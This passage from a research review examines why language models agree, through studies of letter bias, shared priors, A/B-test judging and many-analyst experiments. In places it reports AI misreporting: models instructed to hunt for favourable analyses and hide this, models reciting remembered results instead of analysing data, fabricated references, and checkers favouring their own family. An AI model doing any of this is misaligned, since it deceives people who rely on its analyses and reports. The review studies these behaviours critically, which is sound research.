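Ali also compared 24 models on 500 exam questions, moving the options so that each correct answer appeared once at each letter. Apart from general skill, the largest pattern in the models' correct answers followed the letter of the correct option rather than the question. This pattern depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. When Ali gave a model credit for a question only if it was right in all four positions, the remaining pattern was barely significant and came mostly from a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

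This doesn't refute Kim and colleagues, because Ali tested fairly small models and recorded only whether answers were right, not which wrong option a model chose. But Kim's 60% isn't adjusted for letter preferences, so some of the agreement may come from models that choose the same letter when they don't know the answer.

### Questions about invented concepts

*Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models, now several generations old, on questions that look meaningful but have no true answer. The models invented concepts, wrote multiple-choice questions about them, and named a "correct" answer to each. One question asked which two particles are involved in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist, and the model that wrote it chose neutrino and neutron. Other models then answered the questions in a fresh session, with the options shuffled.

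The answering models picked the writer's answer 54% of the time, versus 25% for random guessing. This rose to 86% when the writer based the question on a paragraph it had already written about the invented concept, even though the answering models never saw that paragraph.

The models' agreement had some basis, because the questions contained clues. For most of the models that wrote questions, the longest option was the "correct" one in over half of the questions based on a paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and picked the writer's answer 35% of the time on the plain questions and 55% on those based on a paragraph. So people could also sometimes work out which answer the writer had in mind, though much less well than the models.

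The models were therefore agreeing about how a language model writes an exam question, and their agreement is not evidence about particle physics. When someone has one model draft a multiple-choice question and then polls other models on it, the votes may partly reflect which option the drafting model seemed to favor.

Zhou and colleagues think overlapping training text is the main cause. Most models from before ChatGPT scored near chance, including one with 20 billion weights. For two newer small models, the versions without assistant training did as well as the finished assistants, which suggests pretraining is enough to produce the effect. The models are probably not recalling particular texts, since web searches for over 90% of the concepts found nothing relevant.

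### Choices with many good answers

When a model answers in its own words, letter preferences and exam-writing clues play no part. In *The One-Word Census*, 95% of the models' answers to "Name a tree" were "oak". When US students listed trees for an earlier study, 31% named oak first. Across 20 such categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' replies on average, compared with 36% of people's first answers. The human task was slightly different and the students were not representative of people in general, but the gap is large.

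The census also suggests that the preference begins before assistant training. Four open models had published versions from before that training. Given a short list of the popular answers in each category, these versions already ranked the overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Training on example answers then made the models give the favorite far more often. Word frequency alone doesn't explain the favorites, because the favorite had the highest word frequency among the models' answers in only 14 of 96 categories.

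The answers that models converge on depend on the request. When asked to name an unusual fruit, 44 models answered durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34% of the time.

A more realistic task is choosing which sentences in a document matter most. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* compared 18 models with people who had highlighted 120 web documents for their own purposes. In a typical document of 70 sentences, with 14 picked by each reader or model, two readers had about 4 picks in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had about 9. The agreement score was 0.093 for the typical pair of models and 0.040 for two readers, after controlling for sentence length and position.

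The models' higher agreement partly reflects how the comparison was made. The models ranked every sentence, so the researchers could use their top choices, but readers who marked too many sentences had some removed at random. Treating the models' choices the same way halved the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude's agreement and the readers', from 0.163 to 0.082. The models also all received the same instruction, while the readers received none.

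The researchers tested how much the instruction matters by giving one model different versions of it. They compared the model's choices with its own earlier choices, since its answers vary even when the prompt is identical. Rewording the instruction preserved 91% of the model's agreement with itself, but changing the goal from picking the most important sentences to predicting what a reader would highlight preserved only 39%.

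The 39% probably overstates the effect of the goal. The new prompt also changed the system message (standing instructions given before the user's request) and the output format, and the model became slightly worse at matching real readers, so poorer performance may explain some of the drop. The researchers also chose how to express the result after seeing the data. Even so, the difference between 91% and 39% is large enough to be useful. Getting the same answer to five rewordings of a question is weak evidence that the answer is robust, because all five share a goal. Models given the same prompt are also given the same goal, which may explain some of their agreement.

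### From meaningless items to open questions

None of these experiments tested whether models that agree on random strings or trees also agree on real underdetermined questions. The closest evidence is from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026). They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar each pair of models was. They then checked whether similar pairs made the same mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, correcting for how likely the other models were to give each wrong answer.

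Two models that give similar replies to open-ended prompts are not noticeably more likely to make the same mistakes on an exam. Once Tieman and Markou allowed for the models' accuracy, the correlation between the difference in meaning of two models' replies and their shared error was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

Similarity in the order of characters in two models' replies weakly predicted how many mistakes they shared. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by how much better the replies compress together than separately. Pairs that differed more had fewer mistakes in common, with a correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and meaning. The direction was the same on all ten benchmarks, but the correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation between pairs. It also depends on a statistical adjustment for how often each character appears. Without that adjustment,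 the relationship is slightly reversed.

Even a strong result would have applied only to exams with known answers. Small shared habits may matter more on underdetermined questions, because the evidence does little to override them. But models have also learned far more about the content of such questions than about a string of symbols. The random-string test therefore proves that models can agree without evidence, but its kappa of 0.35 does not estimate how much of their agreement on an open question lacks evidence.

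A tendency to choose option B could distort a poll with lettered options, and reordering the options would reveal it. But it could not explain why three models, asked without lettered options whether there is life beyond Earth, all cite the size of the universe.

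## Experiments that separate what models expect from what the data show

When models cite the same evidence for an answer, their replies don't show whether they weighed the evidence or expected the answer beforehand. An experimenter can learn more by asking models what they expect before supplying any data, or by keeping the data fixed and changing what the models are likely to expect. Four studies from 2026 use designs like these.

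### Guesses made before seeing any data

Zou and Liu, whose theorem on pooled priors came up earlier, measured priors directly using regression. In its simplest form, regression predicts a quantity such as a house price by multiplying each feature of the house by a number, its coefficient, and adding up the results. The coefficient is how much the prediction changes when that feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. Twenty sales are too few to estimate eight coefficients well, so a sensible starting guess for each can improve the predictions.

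Zou and Liu gave a language model a description of each data set and the names of its features, but not the data itself, and asked for a best guess and a margin of uncertainty for every coefficient. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 three times for most problems and used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller Google model, for most of the more extensive tests. For the real data sets, they treated the coefficients fitted to the full data as the true ones.

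The models' errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated draws, between the two companies' models and across paraphrases of the prompt, except on one problem where the correlation between companies was 0.89. As with outcome noise, part of this correlation arises because the models are compared with the same true values. Each error is a guess minus the true coefficient, so two models that make small, unrelated guesses about large coefficients will have similar errors. Each correlation is also based on only six to ten coefficients.

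The guesses themselves, before any subtraction, avoid the first difficulty, and they correlated at 0.89 to 0.99. Shared knowledge could explain that agreement except on one problem, where Zou and Liu had taken the true coefficients from a random number generator, so the models could not have learned them. Claude's guesses on that problem still correlated with Gemini's at 0.99, about the same as repeated guesses from a single model. This is good evidence of a shared prior, though there were only six coefficients.

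Averaging more answers did not help. On a version of a well-known California housing problem, the total distance between Gemini's guesses and the true coefficients was 1.15 with one draw and 1.16 with an average of twenty. If the errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced the distance to about 0.26. Guessing zero for every coefficient would have given 1.49, so the guesses did contain some information. Averaging sixty answers to twenty rewordings of the prompt did not help either. On two of three problems, that average was further from the truth than the original guesses.

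Treating the draws as independent made the intervals less reliable as more draws were added. On a diabetes data set, intervals that should have contained 90% of the true coefficients contained 76% with one draw and 10% with twenty. This result, measured on real answers, is an example of the "confidently wrong" pool in Zou and Liu's theorem.

A preference for round numbers does not seem to explain the match, although 98% of the guesses were multiples of 0.05. When Zou and Liu added small random amounts to undo the rounding, the correlations barely changed.

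### Where the guesses come from

The models' guesses depend on the words in the prompt. When Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions, Claude guessed zero for every coefficient on every draw. Gemini guessed zero or near zero on all 28 problems they tried.

When Gemini was no longer allowed to answer zero, its answers followed a consistent pattern. The first coefficient was positive every time, the second was negative 94% of the time, the third positive 95% of the time and the fourth negative 83% of the time. These signs were correct about as often as random guesses would be, so the consistency of the answers was not evidence about the data.

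When variables had meaningful names, the guesses often reflected real knowledge. Zou and Liu made up three problems from known formulas, including one about the drop in pressure along a pipe, and did not show Gemini the formulas. Gemini got the sign right for every variable that mattered and gave exactly zero for every variable that didn't, although the sizes were off. It also did well on homes sold in New York in May and June 2026, too recently for the sales to be in its training data. When there were 20 sales to learn from, using its guesses cut prediction error by 5.8% compared with the best standard method.

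The other results were mixed. On the real California data, Claude's guesses raised the average error by about 25%, mostly because of a few extreme test points. Without those points they did better than any standard method. Zou and Liu also tried Gemini's guesses on 18 further data sets, which they chose by a rule fixed in advance:

| Effect of the guesses on prediction error | Data sets |
|---|---|
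| Lower by 1.7% to 7.4% | 6 |
| Little difference | 8 |
| Higher by 8.8% to 57% | 4 |

The 57% came from an artificial data set about pollen. Its description has nothing to do with how its creators generated the numbers, so a prior based on that description could only mislead.

Even a little data can reveal a bad prior. Zou and Liu tested a rule that compares the guesses with a rough estimate from the 20 data points and accepts them only if they are closer to that estimate than zero is. The rule rejected the guesses every time in the pollen case and one other harmful case, but usually accepted them in the remaining two.

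### A shared answer to a different question

Much of the models' shared error on the California problem came from misreading what a regression coefficient measures, which is how price changes with one feature when the others are held fixed. Houses with more bedrooms usually cost more because they tend to be larger. But among houses with the same floor area, an extra bedroom means smaller rooms and may lower the price. The models tended to report the overall relationship between bedrooms and price instead of the one with floor area and the other features held fixed.

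This confusion accounted for 97% of Gemini's squared error on that problem. Once Zou and Liu removed it, the correlations between different models' errors fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. So the models were agreeing on something largely true about house prices, but it answered a different question from the one they were asked.

The explanation is well supported only for California. On the diabetes data the figure was 76%, but it dropped to 3% when Zou and Liu estimated the pattern on one part of the data and checked it on another. On the problem with random coefficients, removing the confusion did not lower the correlations. Zou and Liu also tried clearer instructions, telling Gemini to hold the other features fixed and giving it the correlations among them, but on the real California data the share of the error due to the confusion fell only from 98% to 96%.

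The comparison between companies is also narrow, since it involves Claude Opus 4.7 and two lighter Google models. Zou and Liu acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether several frontier models make errors as similar on this task.

### Which web page will win?

In the regressions, the models had no data. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) gave models evidence too weak to settle the question, then compared their answers with the actual results. The questions came from A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page and measures which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. The models had to pick the winner from screenshots.

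Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells such predictions. Most of the findings are unfavourable to the product, which makes them easier to believe, but the favourable ones deserve more caution.

Dooskin had Gemini 3 Flash vote 16 to 20 times on each of 330 tests from an agency's case library. Its majority choices agreed with the real outcomes at a kappa of 0.14, barely better than chance. On 159 of the tests, Dooskin also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model. Flash's choices agreed with the outcomes at 0.21 and Pro's at 0.18, but the two models' choices agreed with each other at 0.74. Flash's choices under two versions of the prompt agreed at 0.88.

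If Flash and Pro agreed only because both tracked the actual outcomes, the kappa between them would be roughly 0.21 × 0.18, or 0.04, so nearly all of their agreement must come from something else.

Dooskin thinks the agreement comes from folk wisdom about web design that the models picked up in training. That is plausible, but the models also looked at the same screenshots, so they may agree partly because they noticed the same features of a page. The study doesn't separate this from a shared belief about which features sell. Both models are made by Google, so the 0.74 doesn't measure agreement between models from different developers.

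Extra votes added little, whatever their source. The correlation between votes on the same test was between 0.34 and 0.51. By the standard formula, a panel of 16 such votes is equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent ones. Panels that mixed the two models, or the two prompts, did about as well as panels that used a single model or prompt.

Unanimous panels were consistent across runs. Dooskin ran the judge on 109 more tests, and it was unanimous on 33 of them. An earlier run had made a call on 31 of those 33 and picked the same winner every time. But the unanimous choices were right on only 25 of the 33, while always picking the new version would have been right on 31. In one miss, all 36 votes from the two runs went to an interactive sign-up process, but the plain sign-up page won.

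That sample is too small to show that strong agreement is worthless on this task. In the main set, the judge did better on tests where at least 80% of its votes went one way. Among those tests, kappa was 0.31 (interval 0.03 to 0.56) when counting only statistically significant results. However, Dooskin chose the 80% cut-off from four options after seeing the results, and this is the finding Squoosh would most like to be true.

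### Agreement with unreliable labels

Dooskin also claims that the judge agrees more with unreliable labels than with reliable ones. About 44% of the "winners" in the agency's library came from tests without a statistically significant result. If those labels were only noisy, the judge should agree with them less. Dooskin takes the higher agreement as a sign that the agency's staff and the model share ideas about what ought to win.

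The estimates are too imprecise to support this. Kappa was 0.141 for all the labels (interval 0.034 to 0.248) and 0.108 for the significant ones (interval −0.049 to 0.264). The first interval lies entirely within the second, and the significant labels count toward both figures. Dooskin gives no figure for the nonsignificant labels alone. A rough calculation from the other two puts it near 0.17, which is about 0.06 higher than for the significant labels, give or take about 0.2.

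The two groups also differ in how often the old version of the page won, which was 30% of the non-significant tests and 20% of the significant ones. Kappa can change with that balance even if a judge's skill doesn't. The proposed mechanism has a problem too. If the agency simply recorded the version with the higher count as the winner, its staff's expectations could affect which tests they published but not which version won. This comparison therefore isn't evidence for the idea, though the idea may still be right.

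The results from human experts are more convincing. Fifteen people with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests judged 50 pairs of pages. Every pair had a significant result, and the old version had won in half of them. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Yet they agreed with one another more often than chance would predict (kappa = 0.53), which made the fifteen equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts.

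So the pattern isn't unique to language models. The models may have learned it from what people in the trade have written, much as Spiro suggested for forecasting biases. But Dooskin does not report how often the experts and the models chose the same page, so we can't say whether they share the same folk wisdom.

### When the evidence points one way and biology another

Dooskin's judges had little to go on besides their expectations. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) built a puzzle that tests priors harder, by checking whether they can override evidence that a model is able to use.

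In the puzzle, twelve laboratories have repeated some of one another's experiments, but a copying accident has flipped some laboratories' records, so that every increase appears as a decrease and vice versa. If two laboratories report opposite results for the same experiment, exactly one of them must have flipped records. If they report the same result, either both do or neither does. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are flipped.

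Each case has 24 such constraints, and no solution satisfies all of them. One solution satisfies 23, another satisfies 22, and the rest satisfy 21 or fewer. The prompt says that one comparison may be faulty, so only the solution that satisfies 23 fits.

Biological expectations can affect a model's answer when the constraints are presented as ordinary laboratory reports. Suppose two laboratories both report that a substance imitating a virus lowered an immune signal. A model that expects the signal to rise may conclude that both sets of records are flipped. In one version of each case, Zeevi and colleagues arranged the reports so that the runner-up fitted expected biology better. In a neutral version, they reversed both reports of selected experiments. This removed the biological preference but left every constraint unchanged, because two laboratories that agree still agree when both results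 are reversed.

They ran 48 cases on six models:

| Model | Best-supported solution, plain constraints | Best-supported solution, biology favours runner-up | Runner-up, biology favours it | Runner-up, neutral biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 31 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 13 | 34 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35 | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46 | 13 | 34 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 | 15 | 16 | 1 |
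| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44 | 0 | 42 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 solved 46 of the 48 cases when the constraints were stated plainly, so it could do the logic. But it chose the runner-up in 34 cases when that answer matched expected biology, and in only one when the biology was neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers did not differ statistically significantly between the two versions, but all six models chose the runner-up more often when it matched expected biology. Across the six, the share of runner-up answers rose from 11% to 58%.

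Zeevi and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the experiments, including the expected directions, and nobody checked those directions against the literature. The Claude models followed them strongly, which suggests that models from both companies share these expectations, as they would if the expectations came from standard biology.

Preferring the expected answer can be reasonable. A biologist who saw a record full of impossible-looking results might suspect the record, and Zeevi and colleagues don't claim that sticking to the constraints is always more correct. The runner-up matched expectation in 15 to 21 more reports than the best-supported solution did, which is some reason to prefer it if the expectations are reliable. But someone who consults several models could read in every answer that the evidence supports the usual view, even when the evidence in the record slightly favours the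 other one.

The effect was also easy to reduce. Zeevi and colleagues asked the models to put the biology-favoured reports into formal terms before answering, and Claude Opus 5 solved 21 cases. It solved 44 when they added a sentence explaining that two laboratories had carried out each experiment, though the sentence didn't reveal which reports belonged together. Claude therefore seems to have struggled partly because it didn't see which findings to compare, and relied on its expectations instead.

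### How beliefs change as results come in

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) built a large test called EDB-Bio from published biological data. Each item is a hypothesis whose result is known but hidden from the model. One hypothesis might be that a drug raises the activity of a gene in one line of cancer cells. Others concern genes that cancer cells need to grow, or links between genetic variants and human traits. The model sees up to 16 related results and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. On some items it answers before seeing any evidence and again after each new result, which shows its prior and how much each result changes its estimate.

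Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each gave the true one the higher probability about three-quarters of the time. But their Brier scores were 0.288 and 0.277, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. On the drug hypotheses, both models' probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 33 percentage points on average.

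Expecting most such hypotheses to fail may be sensible in the laboratory, since only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene measurements in the original data were positive. But Igoe and colleagues balanced the test so that half the hypotheses were true, so the same prior is wrong there. Telling the models to start from 50% helped their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse. When Igoe and colleagues rescaled the answers using known results, the scores improved to 0.206 and 0.200, so most of the loss came from the level of the probabilities rather than their order.

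The models also reacted too strongly to individual results. Alibaba's Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, was the worst case, changing its log-odds about eight times as much as the outcomes justified. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also overreacted, but by less.

If several models overreact to the same weak result, they can end up agreeing even though their priors differed, whereas updating by Bayes' rule would have kept each model near its prior. This agreement comes from misjudging the likelihood ratio in the same way, and measuring the models' priors beforehand would not reveal it.

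The models do seem to weigh evidence alike. Igoe and colleagues had biologists rank types of evidence by relevance, and when the models departed from this ranking, they often did so together. For example, on the genetic hypotheses, every model gave too much weight, by that ranking, to results about the same variant and a different trait, compared with results about the same gene and the same trait. Igoe and colleagues note that the biologists' ranking could be wrong instead.

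Large reactions to individual results led to little learning overall. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5's odds had moved towards the truth by a factor of only about 1.4 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 58%. This is partly because the test deliberately includes unrelated results, and many of the related ones are inconclusive.

Training helped, but it required hypotheses with known results. Igoe and colleagues at the company Edison Scientific trained versions of Qwen3 on tens of thousands of them. One version's reactions were close to the right size, and all versions beat the 0.25 baseline. When they left one area of biology out of the training, the model's probabilities there were still at roughly the right level, but it was no better than before at telling true hypotheses from false ones. The probabilities may have been at the right level partly because half the hypotheses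 in every area were true.

### From small puzzles to open questions

A forecast combines the prior and the evidence in a single number, so its score doesn't show whether the model started from a bad prior or misread the news. These experiments can distinguish the two because the researchers controlled what the models knew. Some of the methods, including reversing pairs of laboratory reports, work without a known right answer. Hiding the feature names, for example, would have shown that the guesses depended on them even if nobody had known the true coefficients.

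The effect sizes probably won't carry over to other settings. Zou and Liu's regressions had four to ten features and used public data sets, and there is no reason to expect a correlation of 0.99 when models give opinions on a broad question in their own words. Web pages may be an unusually bad case, since experienced people did no better than chance. Where experts can tell right from wrong, the shared beliefs models absorb from them should be more accurate.

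Finding a model's prior on a real scientific controversy is also much harder. Zou and Liu could withhold the housing data, but nobody can withhold the evidence about dark matter from a model already trained on thousands of papers about it. The New York sales avoided this problem only because they were so recent, and even there the model could draw on training data about earlier house prices.

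## What models conclude on open scientific questions

Researchers can study how models approach an open scientific question by giving them a data set and asking what it shows. The answer often depends on choices that the data do not dictate, such as which records to leave out and which other factors to adjust for. Two careful analysts can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same numbers.

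Researchers have measured how much people's conclusions vary by giving many teams the same data set and hypothesis. In the best-known study, 29 teams tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those of light-skinned players.

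Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with language models. They used two of Anthropic's Claude models, two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and three questions, each with its own data:

- whether referees are biased, using the original records
- whether AI tools make programmers slower, using a randomized trial
- whether Americans who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their stated ideology more closely, using election surveys

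Each model received the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. It then wrote and ran its own analysis and stated whether the data supported the hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the full record of all 4,946 runs and passed 3,303 of them as sound.

Even among the sound runs, some estimates on the television question were negative and others positive. Bertran and colleagues saw similar patterns in the other two data sets. They traced the differences to ordinary choices, such as how many other factors to adjust for, what kind of regression to use and how to combine survey years.

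Some of the spread was deliberate, because the researchers also varied the instructions. One version was neutral, a skeptical version told the model to expect the hypothesis to be false, and a third told it to expect the hypothesis to be true. The last two told it to search for analyses that favored the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told it not to disclose this in its report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the stronger search version than under the skeptical one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming question.

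The audit caught many of the worst analyses. It rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's neutral runs and 48% of its runs under the strongest instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely telling a model what to expect made a modest difference.

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) found that models disagreed without such instructions. They gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 12 years of government appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The models had to work out how often each department reappointed people, then test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments. Across 480 attempts, the estimated slopes differed in sign as well as size. Even at temperature zero, runs with identical settings did not always match.

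Most runs nonetheless found no statistically significant relationship. A panel of these models would have looked nearly unanimous about significance while disagreeing about whether the slope was positive or negative. "Not significant" is the default result when evidence is weak, so several models can reach it even when their findings differ.

When the models' reappointment rates differed from a human analyst's, they were almost always lower. This suggests that the models handled some records similarly, though Cui and Alexander do not treat the human analysis as the only valid one.

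Written reports often leave out important choices. Balaji and colleagues used language models to extract every decision from the code and text of Bertran's referee analyses, then grouped rival answers to the same analytic question into "forks". A few forks came up in many analyses, and many others came up rarely. Some decisions appeared in the code but not in the report. Two models that report the same result may therefore have reached it by different routes or by making the same undisclosed choice, and their agreement would be somewhat reassuring only if the routes differed.

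Lists of choices drawn up in advance can miss much of what makes results differ. In one study, 73 human teams analyzed the same question about immigration policy, and the decisions researchers could identify left 95.2% of the variation in results unexplained.

### Why the spread counts against a simple story about priors

Estimates from the same data varied too much between similar models, and even between runs of a single model, for shared expectations to have decided the results. Telling the models to expect a particular result also had little effect. The same seems to hold for people, since the teams' prior beliefs in the human studies were not strongly associated with their results.

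A likely reason is that software calculates the estimate. Once a model has chosen a regression, the software returns the same number whether or not the model expected referees to be biased. Expectations had much more influence in the contradictory-reports puzzle, where models had to interpret written findings.

This is only moderate evidence against shared priors, though. An instruction to expect something differs from an expectation learned in training, and the models may have had no strong prior about appointments in New Brunswick. Prior knowledge also had a more direct effect in pilot runs on the referee data, where some models reported the published findings from memory instead of analyzing the data. Several models that did this would agree closely without having tested anything.

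A single framing can also lead models that would otherwise disagree to the same conclusion. In Bertran's study, all four models supported the hypothesis more often under the strongest search instructions than under the skeptical ones. If four models each support a hypothesis 20% of the time under skeptical instructions, and their runs are otherwise independent, all four will support it together about 0.2% of the time. Raising each model's rate by 66 points, the largest gap in the study, to 86% would raise that chance to about 55%, with no change in the data.

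Specifying the method has a similar effect. When Bertran and colleagues gave the models one human team's written method from the referee study, the estimates clustered around that team's result. This agreement shows that the description was clear enough to follow, but the method could still be wrong.

### Checking answers that nobody can grade

Many open questions have no data set to analyze, so a panel of models can only give its verdict. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, studied how reliable such verdicts are, using 500 unsolved questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. They started with about three million unanswered questions and kept those that were at least two years old, were popular and had no replies. Models then screened the questions for clarity and difficulty, and people made the final selection.

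The questions range from mathematics and physics to history and science fiction. Most seem to be open because nobody has worked out or found the answer, not because the evidence fits several answers equally well. In both cases, the practical problem is that there is no answer key.

Nie and colleagues therefore used models as checkers. Their main procedure has three stages:

1. A model reads only the answer and infers what question it was meant to address. The answer fails if this does not match the real question.
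2. The model looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
3. The model judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model makes each judgment three times, and one rejection is enough to fail the answer.

To measure how reliable the checks were, Nie and colleagues used 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam. Only about 13% of the answers the models checked were right. The last column below, calculated from the published results, shows the consensus ratio for approval, which is how much more likely the checkers were to approve a right answer than a wrong one.

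| Method | Approved answers that were right | Right answers that were approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, simple question | 13% | 91% | 1.02 |
| Five models, majority approves | 18% | 91% | 1.5 |
| Five models, all approve | 25% | 32% | 2.2 |
| One model, three stages | 31% | 34% | 3.0 |
| Two models, three stages, both approve | 40% | 25% | 4.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the first row, approved almost every answer, so its approval was little evidence that an answer was correct. When five models from three developers all approved an answer, the answer was still wrong three times out of four. OpenAI's o3 alone, following a careful procedure, did at least as well as that unanimous vote.

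Nie and colleagues report that the best method judged 85.4% of the answers correctly, slightly below the 87% that rejecting every answer would have scored. The share of approved answers that were right is a more useful measure. It was 40%, compared with 13% of all answers, but the 40% comes from only 40 approved answers.

Simple checks also favored answers from the checking model's own family. Gemini overrated its own answers, and OpenAI's models overrated one another's. The three-stage procedure removed most of this bias. The bias is a reason for caution about Bertran's audit, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own analyses along with the others.

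Answers to 144 of the unsolved questions passed the checks. People could assess 91 of these, and only ten were right. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, which the checks missed. The models date from 2025 and newer ones are far stronger, so the low success rate is out of date.

Ten out of 91 is 11%, well below the 31% to 40% that the three-stage procedures reached on the exam. The rate could be lower even if the checkers were just as careful, because fewer of the answers may have been right to begin with. On an open question, nobody knows in advance what share of the answers is right.

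A proof checker such as Lean can verify a formal mathematical proof without any vote, but no such program exists for claims about dark matter.

### Shared worldviews

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) put much broader questions to eight models from six developers. Their survey had 42 questions, with 119 possible positions, on matters such as human nature, free will and whether there is a god. Many of these are questions that no data could settle. Each model answered the survey ten times.

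The models agreed on about half of the positions. For example, all eight described human nature as both rational and irrational, the social and political order as unjust, and the highest state of consciousness as transcending the ego. They were most divided on a few topics, including whether morality has a transcendent source and whether the world works mechanistically. Only the two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, endorsed collectivism.

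It is hard to say whether agreement on half the positions is a lot. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted a position as agreed if every model endorsed it every time or none ever did, so options that hardly anyone would choose raise the total. But one stray answer out of 80 broke the agreement. There are no human results for this survey, so eight people might have agreed just as often. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also caution that the models are not independent.

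A second questionnaire does have human results, from 5,171 adults. It measures how much someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing and alive. On average, the models scored lower than people on all four scales, and they varied less from one another than people did.

Assistant training may explain this better than shared text. The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range for good, safe and alive, while the version trained as an assistant scored below it on all three. However, this is only one pair of models, and a pretrained model that answered partly at random might also score in the human range, because random answers average near the middle of the scale.

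Prompts also shifted the models' views in the same direction on these questions. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness, non-duality and care shifted more than half of the positions on the main survey. Its largest effects appeared in several models and were toward the views in the prompt. Long conversations between two copies of the same model also had similar effects across models, such as more support for the idea that nature is conscious.

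In a looser exercise that is at most an illustration, Tonetto asked 13 models from 12 organizations to develop a metaphysical framework that explains the nature of the universe. All 13 described a world of relations and processes in which consciousness has a real place, and none endorsed physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Tonetto finds this striking because he considers physicalism the dominant view in academic and scientific institutions.

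But a request to develop a framework invites an original and comprehensive answer, and the view that everything is physical hardly seems to need developing. The frameworks had an average similarity of 0.79 out of a maximum of 1, which is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as essays by 13 people given the same instruction. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues offered fixed options instead, mechanistic explanation was among the topics that divided their models most. Tonetto's result may have more in common with the models' tendency to answer "oak" when asked to name a tree than with a shared view on the question.

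### Named scientific controversies

The most direct evidence would be the probabilities that several models assign to rival answers to specific questions, such as what dark matter is or how Covid-19 began. There have been demonstrations of this, but there seems to be no sound study.

In one of them, Opper's *Was Covid-19 created in a lab?*, all six models voted no. The result depends heavily on the word "created". GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both explained that an accidental leak of a natural virus would be a different claim, and Claude called that an open question. Experts disagree about it. In a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute survey, summarized in the forum post *Most experts believe COVID-19 was probably not a lab leak*, about a fifth of the experts thought a research accident was the more likely origin.

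The six votes do not show how the models would have divided on that question, or whether a model was 55% or 99% confident. Opper describes the six conclusions as independent but also states that the models agreed after discussion.

Some open questions have good human baselines. In the *Big Mysteries Survey* (2026), 1,675 respondents chose the interpretation of quantum mechanics they thought most likely to be correct. About 36% chose the Copenhagen interpretation, the most popular answer, and 11% chose many-worlds. Researchers could put this question to many models in the same words, as Kauk did with the risk from AI, to see whether the models are as divided as physicists.

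If the models all chose the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, they might only be reflecting its popularity. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) describes using models to trace how support for rival explanations of high-temperature superconductivity has shifted in published work. The paper acknowledges that a consensus extracted this way cannot show which explanation is true.

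### Questions that were once open

Testing models on questions that were once open but now have known answers makes it easier to judge a consensus on a question that is still open. In 1913, scientists disagreed about whether the continents had moved and whether the spiral nebulae were other galaxies. They have since settled both questions, so a model trained on modern text can repeat the answers from its training data, while a model trained only on text from before 1914 would have to draw its conclusions from the evidence of the time.

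A retrospective test of agreement would have four steps:

1. Choose hypotheses that were in dispute at a certain date and that later evidence settled, and state them in the language of the time.
2. Find or train several models that have learned only from text written before that date.
3. Ask each model how probable each hypothesis is.
4. Compare how often the models agreed on hypotheses that turned out to be true with how often they agreed on false ones.

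The last step provides the two rates needed for the consensus ratio, which is the share of true hypotheses the models unanimously endorsed divided by the share of false ones. Suppose they unanimously endorsed 15 of 20 true hypotheses and 10 of 20 false ones. The ratio would be 1.5, so their agreement would have been weak evidence that a hypothesis was true.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, compared with about 20% for human experts.

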